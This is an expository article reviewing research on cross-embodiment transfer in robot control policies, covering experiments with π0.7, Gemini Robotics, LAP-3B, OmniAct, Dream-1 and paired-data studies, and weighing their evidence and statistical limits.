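On the egg and dresser tasks, human recordings helped almost as much as a comparable amount of data from the target robot. The gap was larger for clearing the table, where Kareer and colleagues report 25% with human data and 65% with target-robot data. But their main results list 63% for the same task after training with human data. The 25% may refer to a different training mixture, since they describe it as the result for "human data alone", but the paper doesn't explain the difference. They consistently describe target-robot data as better for this task, so I'd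 trust the direction of the gap more than its size.

The researchers also collected 400 demonstrations of the same task on a UR5 arm and used them to train the policy for the ARX arms. The UR5 data and the human data each improved on the baseline, but neither matched data from the ARX arms. The researchers conclude that transfer from people resembles transfer from another robot. However, they used about seven and a half hours of UR5 data and three hours of human data, so the experiment doesn't show that an hour of each is equally useful.

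The team also tested which part of the policy benefited from human data. On the spice-rack and dresser tasks, the policy first predicts a subtask in words, then predicts the movements to carry it out. The team tried all four combinations of training each step with or without human data, and the robot did best when both steps were trained with it.

When only the subtask step was trained with human data, the robot sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by reaching for a bottle that was already on the tray. When only the movement step was, the policy kept outputting instructions to pick up a bottle that the robot had already picked up. The table and egg tasks used no subtask step, so their gains must have come through movement prediction.

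The test by Kareer and colleagues shows that the benefit isn't limited to better verbal plans, but it leaves open whether the robot learned anything from humans about how to move its arms. Besides shaping the motion, the movement step has to determine which bottle an instruction refers to and where the bottle should go, and the mistakes they describe are of this kind.

### Motion transfer in Gemini Robotics

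*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports transfer among three robots. ALOHA and a pair of Franka arms use simple grippers, while Apollo is a humanoid with multi-fingered hands. The team trained one policy on data from all three using a method called Motion Transfer, which is meant to align what the network learns from different bodies. The company has not published how the method works.

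The team tested the policy on 28 tasks that the target robot had not practised but another robot had. ALOHA had to hang tools on a vertical panel and take them down, which the Franka arms had learned to do. Nearly all of ALOHA's own data came from tabletop work, and the panel required movements outside its usual range. The Franka arms had to open drawers, close a pear-shaped container and do some easier packing tasks. Apollo's tasks included sliding open a wardrobe door, a movement missing from its own data.

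The experiment compared three versions of the policy:

1. trained on the target robot's data only
2. trained on all three robots' data without Motion Transfer
3. trained on all three robots' data with Motion Transfer.

The team alternated between the versions on the same robot, so changes in lighting or worn parts were unlikely to favor one version. The version trained on one robot's data did poorly on all three robots' tests, as expected if the tasks were missing from that data.

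Adding the other robots' data did little on ALOHA, which had the most data of its own, until the team also used Motion Transfer. On the Franka arms, the extra data helped and Motion Transfer helped further. Apollo had the least data and gained the most from the other robots' data, but Motion Transfer made less difference there. The developers suggest that Motion Transfer may work less well when the robots' bodies differ more. Apollo's small dataset could also be the reason, and three robots are too few to separate the two explanations.

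This tests transfer better than the π0.7 folding experiment because it includes a policy trained without the other robots' data. It still isn't the ideal grade 2 control, because it removes all of that data at once. Packing a stress ball into a bag might improve with almost any extra manipulation data. This is a less convincing explanation for hanging tape on a wall, since ALOHA had little experience working at a vertical surface.

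Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its public announcement that tasks shown only to ALOHA "also just work" on the other two robots. The report is more qualified. It mainly measures progress, so a robot could earn 0.8 out of 1 for picking up the tape and moving toward the hook, or 0.9 for trying and failing to hang it. The team also plotted success rates, which confirm that the robots completed some of the tasks, but a policy can show clear transfer and still fail often.

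The secrecy around Motion Transfer is a bigger problem for the question about rewards, because outsiders can't check that the training didn't use any. It is less of a problem for the results from pooled data without Motion Transfer, which were better than the single-robot results on both the Franka arms and Apollo.

Google DeepMind announced a successor, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a smaller version, which runs on the robot itself, inherits Motion Transfer. This version can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, which is few-shot transfer to a new robot, or grade 3.

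Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for this smaller version, compares the new model with its predecessor on two robots that neither had seen before the final stage of training. As the amount of data per task increased, the new model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate. The old model reached 6.7% and 33.3%. The two models are different generations of a product, and the published results don't include the new one without Motion Transfer, so a better base model or more training data could explain the improvement equally well.

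### Who chooses the tasks and holds the data

The companies that make these policies also chose the tasks, ran most of the tests and kept most of the training data private. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, an article on the robotics trade site humanoid.guide, raises a similar concern that the 2026 release's figures come from the company without independent tests.

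A company can make a policy look good by choosing tasks that suit it. This affects a success rate such as 80% more than it affects the difference between two policies on the same task, because an easy task helps both. The difference can still mislead, since a company could choose tasks on which it happened to be large. Publishing the list of tasks before running the tests would help.

The training data raise a harder problem, because even the developers may not know everything they contain. After π0.7 managed to use an air fryer, Physical Intelligence searched for the source of the skill and eventually found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related data from a public collection. The company could have missed a recording of the UR5e arms handling cloth in the same way. As a precaution, it excluded the autonomous runs it had collected while testing generalization,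 so failed folding attempts by earlier policies should not have been in π0.7's training data.

Good ablations answer this objection better, because a hidden recording on the target robot should help the comparison policy too. If ALOHA's data had secretly included a lot of practice at hanging tools, the policy trained only on ALOHA should have done well on the panel, but it did poorly. If the robot data had taught egg sorting, the robot-only policy should have scored well above chance. Folding a shirt is the most impressive of these skills, but the π0.7 folding result has no such comparison, so it is the most open to this objection.

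Ablations still require us to trust that the company trained the comparison policy with equal care and would have published a disappointing result. Outsiders with access to a finished policy could repeat the folding test, but they would need the training data to retrain it without the folding recordings and see whether the skill disappeared.

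## Controlling robots that were absent from training

π0.7 had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, but its training data showed how those arms move. At grade 4, the policy has no data from the target robot. An engineer connects the cameras and the controller, someone types an instruction, and the policy has to issue useful commands straight away. *LAP*, published in February 2026, describes LAP-3B as the first VLA to do this with substantial success. It mentions an earlier policy, RDT2, that also ran on new robots, but only on ones with the same gripper and wrist camera as the robots in its training data.

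### How released policies fail on unfamiliar robots

Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, report a failed transfer. They ran OpenVLA, without further training, on a UR5e, a close relative of the UR5 arm that supplied about 1.2% of OpenVLA's training data. They first rebuilt a cloth-sweeping scene from the UR5 recordings as closely as they could, then set up a pick-and-place scene of their own. In both scenes the arm moved stably in one direction and soon nearly stopped. When they moved the objects, the arm followed much the same path as before.

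No success rates were reported, and the arm was only partly new to the policy, so this test was easier than a true grade 4 test. Because OpenVLA failed even this easier test, the new background, lighting and objects may have mattered as much as the arm.

A check on one UR5 recording suggests that the policy made little use of the camera images. Given the original images, OpenVLA predicted a path of roughly the right shape, but 30 to 40% too short. Hochedel and Lalonde attribute the shortfall to the 256 bins, but rounding to the middle of a bin changes an action by at most 0.2% of its range. When they added enough noise to make the cloth hard to see, the predicted path changed only moderately. A policy can do fairly well on its own training data by repeating a typical path, but that path may not work on a new table.

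Hochedel and Lalonde also tried grade 3, fine-tuning OpenVLA on small sets of 30 to 120 demonstrations from their own arm. Accuracy on the training data soon reached 100%, and training went much the same way when they replaced the images with black ones, so the network was fitting the recorded actions without using the camera. A small network with no robot pretraining followed the demonstrated paths more steadily than OpenVLA or its successor, OpenVLA-OFT. Comparing against a network without that pretraining is the right test for grade 3, and here pretraining on many robots didn't help. But most of the demonstrations were scripted, and the researchers attributed much of the trouble to mismatches in their data and control software. Their results are better evidence of how easily adaptation goes wrong than of how well it can work.

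*LAP* reports a broader test of five openly released policies on three unfamiliar arms. OpenVLA, X-VLA, MolmoAct, the base version of π0.5, and a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the DROID dataset all had a success rate of zero.

Four of the five also achieved almost nothing on the DROID robot, a Franka arm that the developers count as familiar, so their zeros on new arms can't be attributed to the change of body. The fine-tuned π0.5 is more informative because it worked well on the DROID robot but failed completely on the other three.

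### Describing motions in words

LAP-3B learns from recordings that software has translated into short phrases, with no labeling by hand. If the gripper moves 4.8 cm forward and 2.1 cm down over the next stretch of a recording, the software adds up the small motions, rounds the totals to whole centimeters, and writes "move forward 5 cm" and "move down 2 cm". Every phrase has a verb, a direction, a number and a unit, and rotations become phrases such as "tilt forward 45 degrees". Half of the phrases describe the motion relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper, and the prompt specifies which.

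The backbone, a pretrained vision-language model, learns by behavioral cloning. It takes the camera images, the hand's current pose and the instruction, and predicts phrases that describe the demonstrator's motion.

A separate action expert learns the exact motions by flow matching, much as in π0. It receives the backbone's internal features but not the phrase, and the developers block its training signal from changing those features. When the robot runs, the backbone processes the images and the instruction, and the action expert turns the resulting features into hand motions 25 times a second. The backbone doesn't write phrases then because that would be too slow, so the phrases help only through what the backbone learned by predicting them.

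LAP-3B also scales all actions by a single range calculated over the whole training set, and keeps that range on new robots. An action value that represents a 5 cm movement on one arm therefore represents 5 cm on every arm, unlike in RT-X.

### Why a shared action format was not enough

The three unfamiliar arms were a Franka with a different gripper and wrist camera, a six-joint YAM and a seven-joint Kinova. Each attempted two tasks, such as putting an object into a container, pulling a tissue from a box, or pouring from a bowl. On average, LAP-3B completed the whole task in more than 50% of trials.

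To test whether the phrases were responsible, the developers trained three other versions with the same architecture and data. In the first, the backbone predicted FAST tokens, which compress action sequences into symbols with no meaning in ordinary language. In the second, it predicted no actions, so only the action expert learned from them. In the third, it predicted actions as strings of digits, and this version barely moved the robot. On the new arms, the best of the three did about half as well as LAP-3B, trailing it by roughly 30 percentage points. On the familiar DROID robot, LAP-3B led the first two by only about 15 points.

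*LAP* concludes from this that a shared action space, meaning one command format for every robot, is not enough for transfer. OpenVLA and X-VLA use hand commands and scored zero. The matched versions are better evidence because they learned from the same hand motions as LAP-3B and still did much worse.

But the best of them still succeeded in perhaps a quarter of its trials. All the matched versions used hand commands, so the experiment can't show how much the shared format contributed. The format may well be necessary, with the phrases adding to its effect.

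It is also unclear why the phrases help. The developers say that the backbone was already trained on words such as "forward", so predicting them disturbs its general knowledge less than predicting arbitrary symbols does. But the phrases may also help because they are much coarser than FAST sequences. They give the total motion in whole centimeters and leave out the small movements along the way, which are probably the most specific to one robot. A version that predicted the same rounded totals in arbitrary symbols would separate the two explanations.

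On recordings from the new arms, LAP-3B's predicted actions were only about 10% closer to the demonstrated ones than the FAST version's, but its success rate was about twice as high. Success depends on a long series of predictions, and one bad grasp can end a trial, so the average error per action doesn't predict well how a policy will perform on a robot.

LAP-3B still needed demonstrations for harder tasks. With 20 demonstrations of hanging a roll of tape on a rack, it reached about 50% task progress on the YAM, while the matched versions needed about two and a half times as many to do the same. Because the matched versions had the same pretraining on many robots, this grade 3 result measures the benefit of the phrases, not of the pooled data.

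### How much twenty trials can show

The developers ran 20 trials for each task on each arm. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of them. Its true success rate $p$ could be lower than 50%, and the question is how low it could be before 10 or more successes would be a surprise. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the rate at which that would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{20-k}=0.025 .$$

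The solution is about 0.27, and the matching calculation for the upper limit gives about 0.73, so a score of 50% on one task is compatible with any true success rate between those limits. Even 0 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%.

The average over all six combinations of arm and task is more reliable because it covers 120 trials. With that many trials, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. If the best matched version scored 25%, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so chance is a poor explanation for LAP-3B's lead.

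These margins apply only to more trials on the same arms with the same tasks, however. They say nothing about a fourth arm. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, tried one, a small arm called OpenYAM with a fine-tipped gripper. LAP-3B failed in all 20 pick-and-place trials, usually while trying to grasp the object. Fan and colleagues cite a success rate of 30% for LAP-3B on the related YAM. If that rate had applied here, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been

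$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008 .$$

So the new gripper, the cameras or the task made a large difference, even though LAP-3B had controlled this kind of arm before.

### Describing the robot's joints to the network

LAP-3B predicts only where the hand should go, so the controller has to handle the differences between arms. Fan and colleagues instead gave their policy, OmniAct, a detailed description of the arm it controls.

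The description is a graph in which each joint and each fingertip is a node. A node's token encodes its type, its current setting, its position and, for a joint, the axis it moves along or around. Links between the nodes represent how the arm fits together. Each node has one token per camera, which gives its position in that camera's three-dimensional frame, so the network can relate the elbow's position to the shelf in the same view. If robot B's forearm is 60 cm long, its wrist appears 60 cm from its elbow. Engineers must supply a model of the arm and the exact position of each camera.

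The network has 12 slots for nodes and leaves some empty for simple arms. It predicts how far each joint should move and how the gripper's pose should change, and the robot's control software uses both predictions. OmniAct is small, with 400 million parameters.

A network can't learn how forearm length affects movement from only a few examples, so the team generated arms by computer, varying joint types, link lengths, stiffness and weight. About 84% of the candidates collided with themselves, and 97.5% of the rest couldn't reach ordinary grasping positions, which left about 4 usable arms in every 1,000. The team kept a million usable arms. About 800,000 of them produced at least one successful recording, and the team held some of those back for testing.

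### Demonstrations from a planner

OmniAct's training data was generated in a simulator, without human demonstrations. A planner moved each arm toward a series of target poses, such as a grasp on a mug followed by a position above a tray. At each step, it searched for a nearby motion that that arm could make. The team rotated the grasps at random so that the arms wouldn't all approach from above. About 35% of the attempts succeeded, and the team kept only those, which came to about a million recordings and 2,700 hours.

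The policy then learned by flow matching to reproduce the recorded motions, so its training was still imitation, with no reward in the loss. Someone who holds that only rewards transfer could answer that the goal explains the transfer. For every arm, the planner used that arm's own joints to work toward a specified goal, and keeping only the successful attempts is like scoring each recording 1 or 0. That is a fair description of how the data was made. But the laundry has recordings of people steering one robot, and no planner that can fold a shirt with whichever arm is used.

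OmniAct does not use the planner when it controls an arm that was absent from its training data. The network receives only the images, the instruction and the graph, and it produces suitable motions by generalizing from motions it learned to copy. This result is evidence against the idea that a cloned policy becomes useless when the robot's body changes.

### OmniAct's results

The simulated test had 2,000 episodes, all with arms and scenes absent from training. OmniAct succeeded in 63.0% of them, the strongest baseline in 57.9%, and a version of π0.5 trained on the real DROID robot in 17.8%.

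The comparison with π0.5 mostly reflects the training data. OmniAct was trained on the same kinds of task in the same simulator, with hundreds of thousands of arms, while both the arms and the simulated world were new to π0.5. π0.5's results on individual tasks are more informative. On a simulated version of the Franka, an arm it had been trained on, it picked up the object in 29.5% of episodes and closed a door or drawer in 73.4%. On the generated arms, those rates were 1.9% and 69.2%. A grasp usually fails if it is several centimeters off, but a push that inaccurate can still close a drawer.

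The strongest baseline used the same simulated recordings and camera views as OmniAct but had no graph of the joints, so the graph added about five points in simulation, roughly three standard errors. The number of training arms mattered more. OmniAct's success rate fell to 56.5% with half the arms and to 36.2% with an eighth, although fewer arms also meant fewer recordings.

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, control the simulated arms. On the three kinds of task it attempted, it succeeded in 41.1% of episodes, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct. With twice as many steps, it succeeded in 54.8%. GPT-6 Astra's two percentages fit 30 and 40 successes in 73 episodes, so the remaining gap of 10 points could be due to chance. General models have since improved. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every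 dedicated robot policy in its index of robot-control benchmarks.

This makes grade 4 results harder to interpret, because a large general model may already contain much relevant knowledge from other sources. If a policy built on such a model succeeds on a new robot, that success alone does not show that the robot demonstrations transferred. Researchers would also have to test the model without training it on those demonstrations.

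On real robots, the team ran 20 pick-and-place trials per arm, with no fine-tuning of OmniAct on either.

| Policy | Arms in its training data | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | Generated arms only | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Same data and views, no joint graph | Generated arms only | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2 (one version per arm) | Franka or YAM | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| π0.5 | Franka | 13 of 20 | Could not run safely |
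| LAP-3B | Franka, among others | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

OmniAct succeeded 13 times on the OpenYAM, while MolmoAct2, which had trained on that type of arm, succeeded 7 times. The difference is only two standard errors, so OmniAct may not really be better. Its advantage over the version without a graph is much clearer. The two performed similarly on the Franka, but the version without a graph never succeeded on the OpenYAM.

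Fan and colleagues suggest that a large number of generated arms is enough for a robot that resembles them, and that the graph becomes important for an unusual one. The data on the two arms fit this. The Franka was absent from OmniAct's training, but at least one generated arm was very similar to it. The OpenYAM has a shorter reach than almost 99% of the generated arms and much weaker joints than most. But it is only one unusual arm, and results could differ for another.

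The team also saw that when the container was close to the object, OmniAct sometimes swung the OpenYAM's long last link around instead of lifting and lowering the whole arm. On the Lite6, which has a short reach, it grasped a distant object from the side, while on the OpenYAM it grasped an object at the same distance from above. The planner's recordings contain grasps from many directions, so OmniAct could learn the sideways grasp from them, but it still had to select that grasp for the arm that needed it.

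### Dream-1, in its company's account

Dream Labs, founded by former Nvidia researchers, released Dream-1 in October 2026. Customers send camera images and an instruction over the internet and receive commands for their robot. Dream-1 is a world action model, which predicts both the robot's actions and how the scene will look next. It learns from videos of people doing everyday tasks, according to *Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?* (Koetsier, 2026).

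It builds on a grade 3 result. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that an earlier model, DreamZero, adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of play data and could then attempt tasks that were missing from that data.

Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) goes further and announces control of unfamiliar robots with no data from them. The company shows Dream-1 running 27 simulated robots and a series of real ones, including the PR2, a research robot from 18 years ago. It labels the simulated runs, up to five per robot, as "picked". Selected runs show that Dream-1 can sometimes control these robots, but not how often it fails. The company fairly describes this evidence as "early signs" of zero-shot transfer to new bodies.

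吕 (2026), in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives Dream-1 an average task score of 59%, based on the company's own evaluation, and warns that such a score is not a success rate in a home or factory. Koetsier mentions 80% success for simple pick-and-place. Neither figure is broken down by robot, so we can't tell how much worse Dream-1 does on a robot it has never trained on.

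Dream-1 is for robots with two arms and parallel grippers, whose two fingers slide together. As 吕 explains, it doesn't cover walking, many-fingered hands or whole-body control. It outputs gripper poses without planning the path of the rest of the arm, so it may fail near obstacles, at the limits of a joint's movement, or on arms that bend very differently. The company offers customers who run into these problems a version fine-tuned on a small number of their own demonstrations.

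### How new the robots were

One of LAP-3B's three new robots was the same model of arm as the DROID robot in its training data, with a different gripper and wrist camera. These changes can be enough to make a policy fail, as the released VLAs showed, but they are small changes to the body. The other two, the YAM and the Kinova, were different arms, each with a gripper that opens and closes. OmniAct's robots were all single arms with simple grippers, most with a reach of 0.9 to 1.7 m, and Dream-1's all had two arms and parallel grippers. None of these systems had to transfer a skill from a gripper to a hand with separate fingers, or from one arm to two. Both *LAP* and Fan and colleagues leave two-armed robots to future work.

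The objection that the robots were too alike is therefore strongest against LAP-3B and Dream-1, which leave joint motions to each robot's controller. It is weaker against OmniAct, which must compute joint motions for arms that differ in length, stiffness and number of joints.

These changes are small compared with the variety of robots in the world, but they include changes to the set of possible actions, which the formal work on transferring rewards keeps fixed. OmniAct controlled arms with six, seven or eight joints, so the possible actions differed between robots.

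## Which training data produce transfer

Fan and colleagues improved OmniAct by adding generated arms, all of which shared one simulator, one planner and the same kinds of task. Pooled data from real robots vary much more, because each lab uses its own robot, camera, table and tasks. Several teams have kept the network fixed, varied only the data, and found that another robot's recordings can greatly improve a policy or make it worse.

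### When the robot, the background and the task coincide

Suppose lab A records only robot A folding shirts in front of a gray wall, and lab B records only robot B stacking cups in front of a white wall. A network trained on both sets could learn to follow instructions, or it could learn the simpler rule of folding when the wall is gray and stacking when it is white.

| | Robot | Wall | Instruction | Result of the wall rule |
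|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, lab A | A | Gray | Fold the shirt | Folds (correct) |
| Training, lab B | B | White | Stack the cups | Stacks (correct) |
| Test, lab B | B | White | Fold the shirt | Stacks (wrong) |

Both rules fit every recording, so the cloning loss doesn't distinguish between them. A policy that had learned the wall rule would fail the grade 2 test in the last row, and robot A's shirt recordings would then appear useless for training robot B, even if the two bodies were perfectly compatible.

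Reliance on features that have nothing to do with the task is known as shortcut learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measure the opportunity for it with normalized mutual information,

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} ,$$

where $u$ is a relevant feature (here the instruction) and $v$ an irrelevant one (the wall). $H$ is the uncertainty about a feature in bits, and $I$ is how much of the uncertainty about the instruction disappears once we know the wall. With two equally common instructions and two walls, each has 1 bit of uncertainty. The wall settles the instruction completely, so $I = 1$ and $\bar I = 1$.

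Now let both labs spend half their time folding towels. Towels make up half of all recordings, and shirts and cups a quarter each, which gives $H(u) = 1.5$ bits. Knowing the wall still leaves 1 bit, so $I = 0.5$ and

$$\bar I=\frac{2\times 0.5}{1.5+1}=0.4 .$$

The wall rule is now wrong for half of the recordings, so training pushes the network to use the instruction. The network could still take a shortcut by folding a towel whenever the instruction mentions one and following the wall rule otherwise. This shortcut disappears only if both labs record shirts and cups in the same proportions.

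Open X-Embodiment closely resembles the two labs. Xing and colleagues found that most of its component datasets show little variety and hardly overlap visually. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the WidowX recordings. All three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, a task found only in the Google robot's recordings. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which features caused this.

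Their test on a real arm is easier to interpret. They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of recordings, each with its own camera position and its own object. When they asked for the object from one set using the camera position from the other, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions raised the success rate to 75%. Adding artificial images of each scene from the other position instead raised it to 55%.

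The arm was the same throughout, so a difference between bodies did not cause the failure. In a dataset with many robots, researchers could easily mistake the same failure for a limit on transfer between bodies. Extra variety can also make the problem worse. In a simulated version, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and success on the swapped combinations fell to zero.

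### Recording the same thing on two robots

If the problem is that everything changes at once, one remedy is to change only the robot. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, tested this remedy. (Yang also led the earlier study that combined arm and navigation data.) They distinguish two properties of a dataset:

- Coverage is the range of variation in the data. Diverse coverage samples cameras, bodies or scenes broadly, while targeted coverage fills gaps relative to the target robot.
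- Pairing is how closely recordings from different robots correspond. Unpaired recordings share only a task label. Task-paired ones also share the objects, starting positions and goal, and trajectory-paired ones show the task done in the same way.

A data analogy is a set of paired recordings, such as one of robot A and one of robot B lifting the same mug from the same spot along a similar path.

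Finding such pairs takes some care because robots move at different speeds. Suppose robot A's hand is 30, 20, 10 and then 0 cm from the mug at successive steps, and robot B's is 30, 30, 20, 10, 10 and 0 cm away. The approach is the same, but a step-by-step comparison finds a 10 cm difference at the second step. Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one step match several. If $d(a_i,b_j)$ is the difference between step $i$ of one recording and step $j$ of the other, the lowest total cost of matching everything up to those steps is

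$$D(i,j)=d(a_i,b_j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\,D(i,j-1),\,D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

The total is zero for these two recordings. Yang and colleagues compare the hand's position and orientation, the gripper's opening, and the distance to the nearest relevant object until the first stable grasp. In simulation, they pick the closest match from a pool of generated recordings. With real robots, operators first set up the same scene for both.

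Pairing only determines which recordings go into the training set. The network never receives the matches, and training uses the ordinary behavior cloning loss.

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations from the target robot, recorded with objects, skills or scenes that differed from the test, plus a fixed amount of data from other robots. The table shows the success rates in simulation with diverse coverage. Using the same amount of extra data from the target robot instead gave a 75% success rate.

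| What differs from the target | Target data only | Unpaired | Task-paired | Trajectory-paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 35% | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| Appearance | 35% | 54% | 62% | 68% |
| Arm and gripper | 24% | 28% | 48% | 64% |

When the viewpoint changed, unpaired data closed 29 points of the 40-point gap between the target-only result and the upper bound. When the body changed, the gap was 51 points. Unpaired data closed 4 of those points, which is within the margin of error, while trajectory-paired data closed 40. Increasing the number of different bodies from two to ten raised the unpaired result only from 24% to 28%.

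A new camera position changes how the scene looks but not what the hand should do, so a network trained on many positions can learn to ignore the difference. A new gripper, however, may change the correct action. With unpaired recordings, the network can fit each robot separately, as a set of single-robot clones would. Pairing the recordings, for example by putting the same mug in the same place for both robots, leaves only the body to account for the difference between their actions. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't include an examination of the network's internals to check it.

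On real robots, Yang and colleagues compared training on a selection from Open X-Embodiment with training on the same selection plus paired recordings. Adding the recordings raised average success across two tasks and three pairs of robots from 50% to about 73%. The paper gives the improvement as 22.5% in its summary and 25% in its main text. Both figures are in percentage points, and the individual results average 23.3. This comparison isolates the effect of pairing less well than the simulated one, because the paired recordings seem to include the test tasks and the Open X-Embodiment data may not. Some of the gain could therefore come from more relevant data.

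In another of their results, policies trained with the WidowX's Bridge recordings but no paired data failed completely at two Bridge tasks on other robots. Adding paired data raised success to as much as 75% for putting a strawberry in a pot and 65% for stacking blocks. The laundry might therefore be able to use its old shirt recordings if it has both robots do some simpler tasks side by side, although cloth is much harder to handle than strawberries.

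Researchers can also create pairs by editing existing recordings. Ji and colleagues remove the robot from each frame, fill in the background, and insert a simulated robot that follows the same hand path. This puts nine robots into the same scenes. Fine-tuning OpenVLA and π0 on the edited recordings improved success by 24–45% on combinations of arm and gripper that the added data did not include. In simulation, the added data also made policies for the original robot more resistant to changes in lighting and to blocked views, so at least part of the benefit is visual.

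### Predicting where the hand will go

In *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) link robots by training a network to predict both actions and descriptions that should look similar on any robot. These descriptions were boxes around the relevant objects, phrases such as "move left and down" (much like those used to train LAP-3B), and hand traces, which show the path the hand is about to follow as points in the camera image. Different robot arms reaching for the same mug have nearly the same trace, even though they need different joint motions.

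The source robots were three simulated arms, with a combined 900 or 3,000 generated demonstrations per task. The three target robots each had 50 human demonstrations per task. Two of them, a Panda and a Jaco, had a gripper that appeared in the source data. The third was a Panda with its original gripper, which did not appear in the source data.

Of the three descriptions, hand traces generally helped most, but the paper shows the size of that gain only in a chart. It gives figures for a network trained on all three. On three of the four tasks, the descriptions added about 5 points when the network had only the target robot's data, 15 with the smaller source dataset, and 19 with the larger one, so they were most useful when there were other robots to learn from. On the fourth task, turning on a faucet, the gain shrank from 22 points to 4 and then 1 as source data was added. Faucets vary little,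 and source data alone probably brought the policy close to the best score it could reach.

With the larger source dataset and the descriptions, the Panda and the Jaco often matched or beat policies trained on 900 demonstrations per task from the same robot. This comparison favors transfer, because the other robots supplied more than three times as much data. The Panda with the unfamiliar gripper did much worse than its same-robot policy, and it did better with traces alone than with all three descriptions.

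The robots in these simulations shared a controller, and their recordings had the same range of camera positions, scenes and tasks, so the data were loosely matched before the network made any predictions. Sridhar and colleagues then tested two real arms with different control systems, using the simulated source data and 50 real demonstrations per task. Without the descriptions, the source data raised task progress by only 7 points over the real demonstrations alone. Training with the descriptions added another 28 points.

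Another version was pretrained on the source robots' images with boxes and traces but no actions. On two pick-and-place tasks, it scored 11 points higher overall than a version that had learned the source robots' actions without descriptions. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on copying the other robots' commands, although a trace still records how the demonstrator's hand moved. Pretraining without actions didn't help with the unfamiliar gripper.

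### More bodies or more recordings

Datasets with more robots usually also contain more recordings, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) separates them using simulated walking robots. The researchers generated 1,012 robots with two, four or six legs and varied their limb lengths, joint limits and number of knees. They held back a fifth of these robots from training, then measured how well a single network, given a description of each robot's joints, controlled them.

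As the share of training robots rose from 5% to 100%, the average walking score on unseen robots rose from 18 to nearly 30. With only 5% of the robots, about 40, quadrupling the number of recordings brought the network close to its best score, and further recordings added almost nothing. For four- and six-legged robots tested separately, the benefit of adding robots leveled off at around 100, while humanoids were still improving at the largest number tested. The network also walked on two real robots it hadn't trained on, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and, less well, the humanoid Unitree H1.

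Differences in training may explain why this seems to conflict with the result that ten bodies were hardly better than two. The walking study used hundreds of bodies, all trained on the same skill on flat ground, so the network could not use differences in lab or task as a shortcut. The network also received joint descriptions that specified how the bodies differed.

The team first trained a separate expert for each robot by reinforcement learning, using one general reward design, and then trained the final network to clone the experts. The reward design worked on hundreds of bodies, which could support the view that only rewards transfer. However, training the experts with it took 2 trillion simulated steps, whereas the cloned network walked on new bodies without further training. The researchers wrote the reward by hand, so the study provides no evidence about rewards inferred from demonstrations.

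Pretraining on data from many robots may not be necessary if the new robot will have demonstrations of its own. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that models pretrained on consistent, high-quality data from a single robot adapted to other robots at least as well as models pretrained on the multi-robot dataset Open X-Embodiment. The two datasets differ in both quality and number of robots, so this result isn't evidence that variety is harmful. It does suggest that a policy cloned from one body can be a good starting point for another.

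### Recordings made without a robot

A handheld gripper makes demonstrations much cheaper. A person performs a task with it while a camera records, and software recovers the gripper's path. The recording contains hand motions but no robot arm.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a policy pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of these recordings. To measure the recordings' effect, the developers trained versions of the policy on different fractions of a subset of about 20,000 hours, because using the full set would have required too much computing. They then gave every version the same second round of training, mostly on recordings from the company's own robots. They tested the versions on four household tasks from that second round, in places and with objects that were not in the training data.

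Without handheld data, the policy succeeded 26% of the time. Adding an eighth of the handheld data, about 2,500 hours, raised the success rate to 53%, and adding all 20,000 hours raised it to 75%. The last doubling of the data added 6 points. On a shoe-tidying task, the success rate rose from zero to 75%.

These gains are grade 1, since the robots had practised the tasks. They are large, but the two bodies differed only mildly. The person and the robot both used a gripper, the developers gave every gripper the same axes, and the robot's controller moved the arm. Also, no comparison model was trained on the same videos without learning the motions, so better recognition of homes and objects could explain part of the improvement.

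*HiFi-UMI* (2026) tested similar data on tasks missing from pretraining. A policy pretrained on 4,000 hours of handheld recordings needed less task data to perform well, and it continued to outperform a version trained only on the task.

### When extra data make a policy worse

The clearest measurements of harm come from Wang and colleagues, who used the same network and action format throughout and added data sources in stages. They started with a selection from Open X-Embodiment, then added real recordings from more robots, then simulated recordings, and finally recordings with joint commands.

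| Pretraining data | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| Open X-Embodiment selection | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| Plus more real robots | 73.8% | 48.8% |
| Plus simulated recordings | 72.1% | 49.6% |
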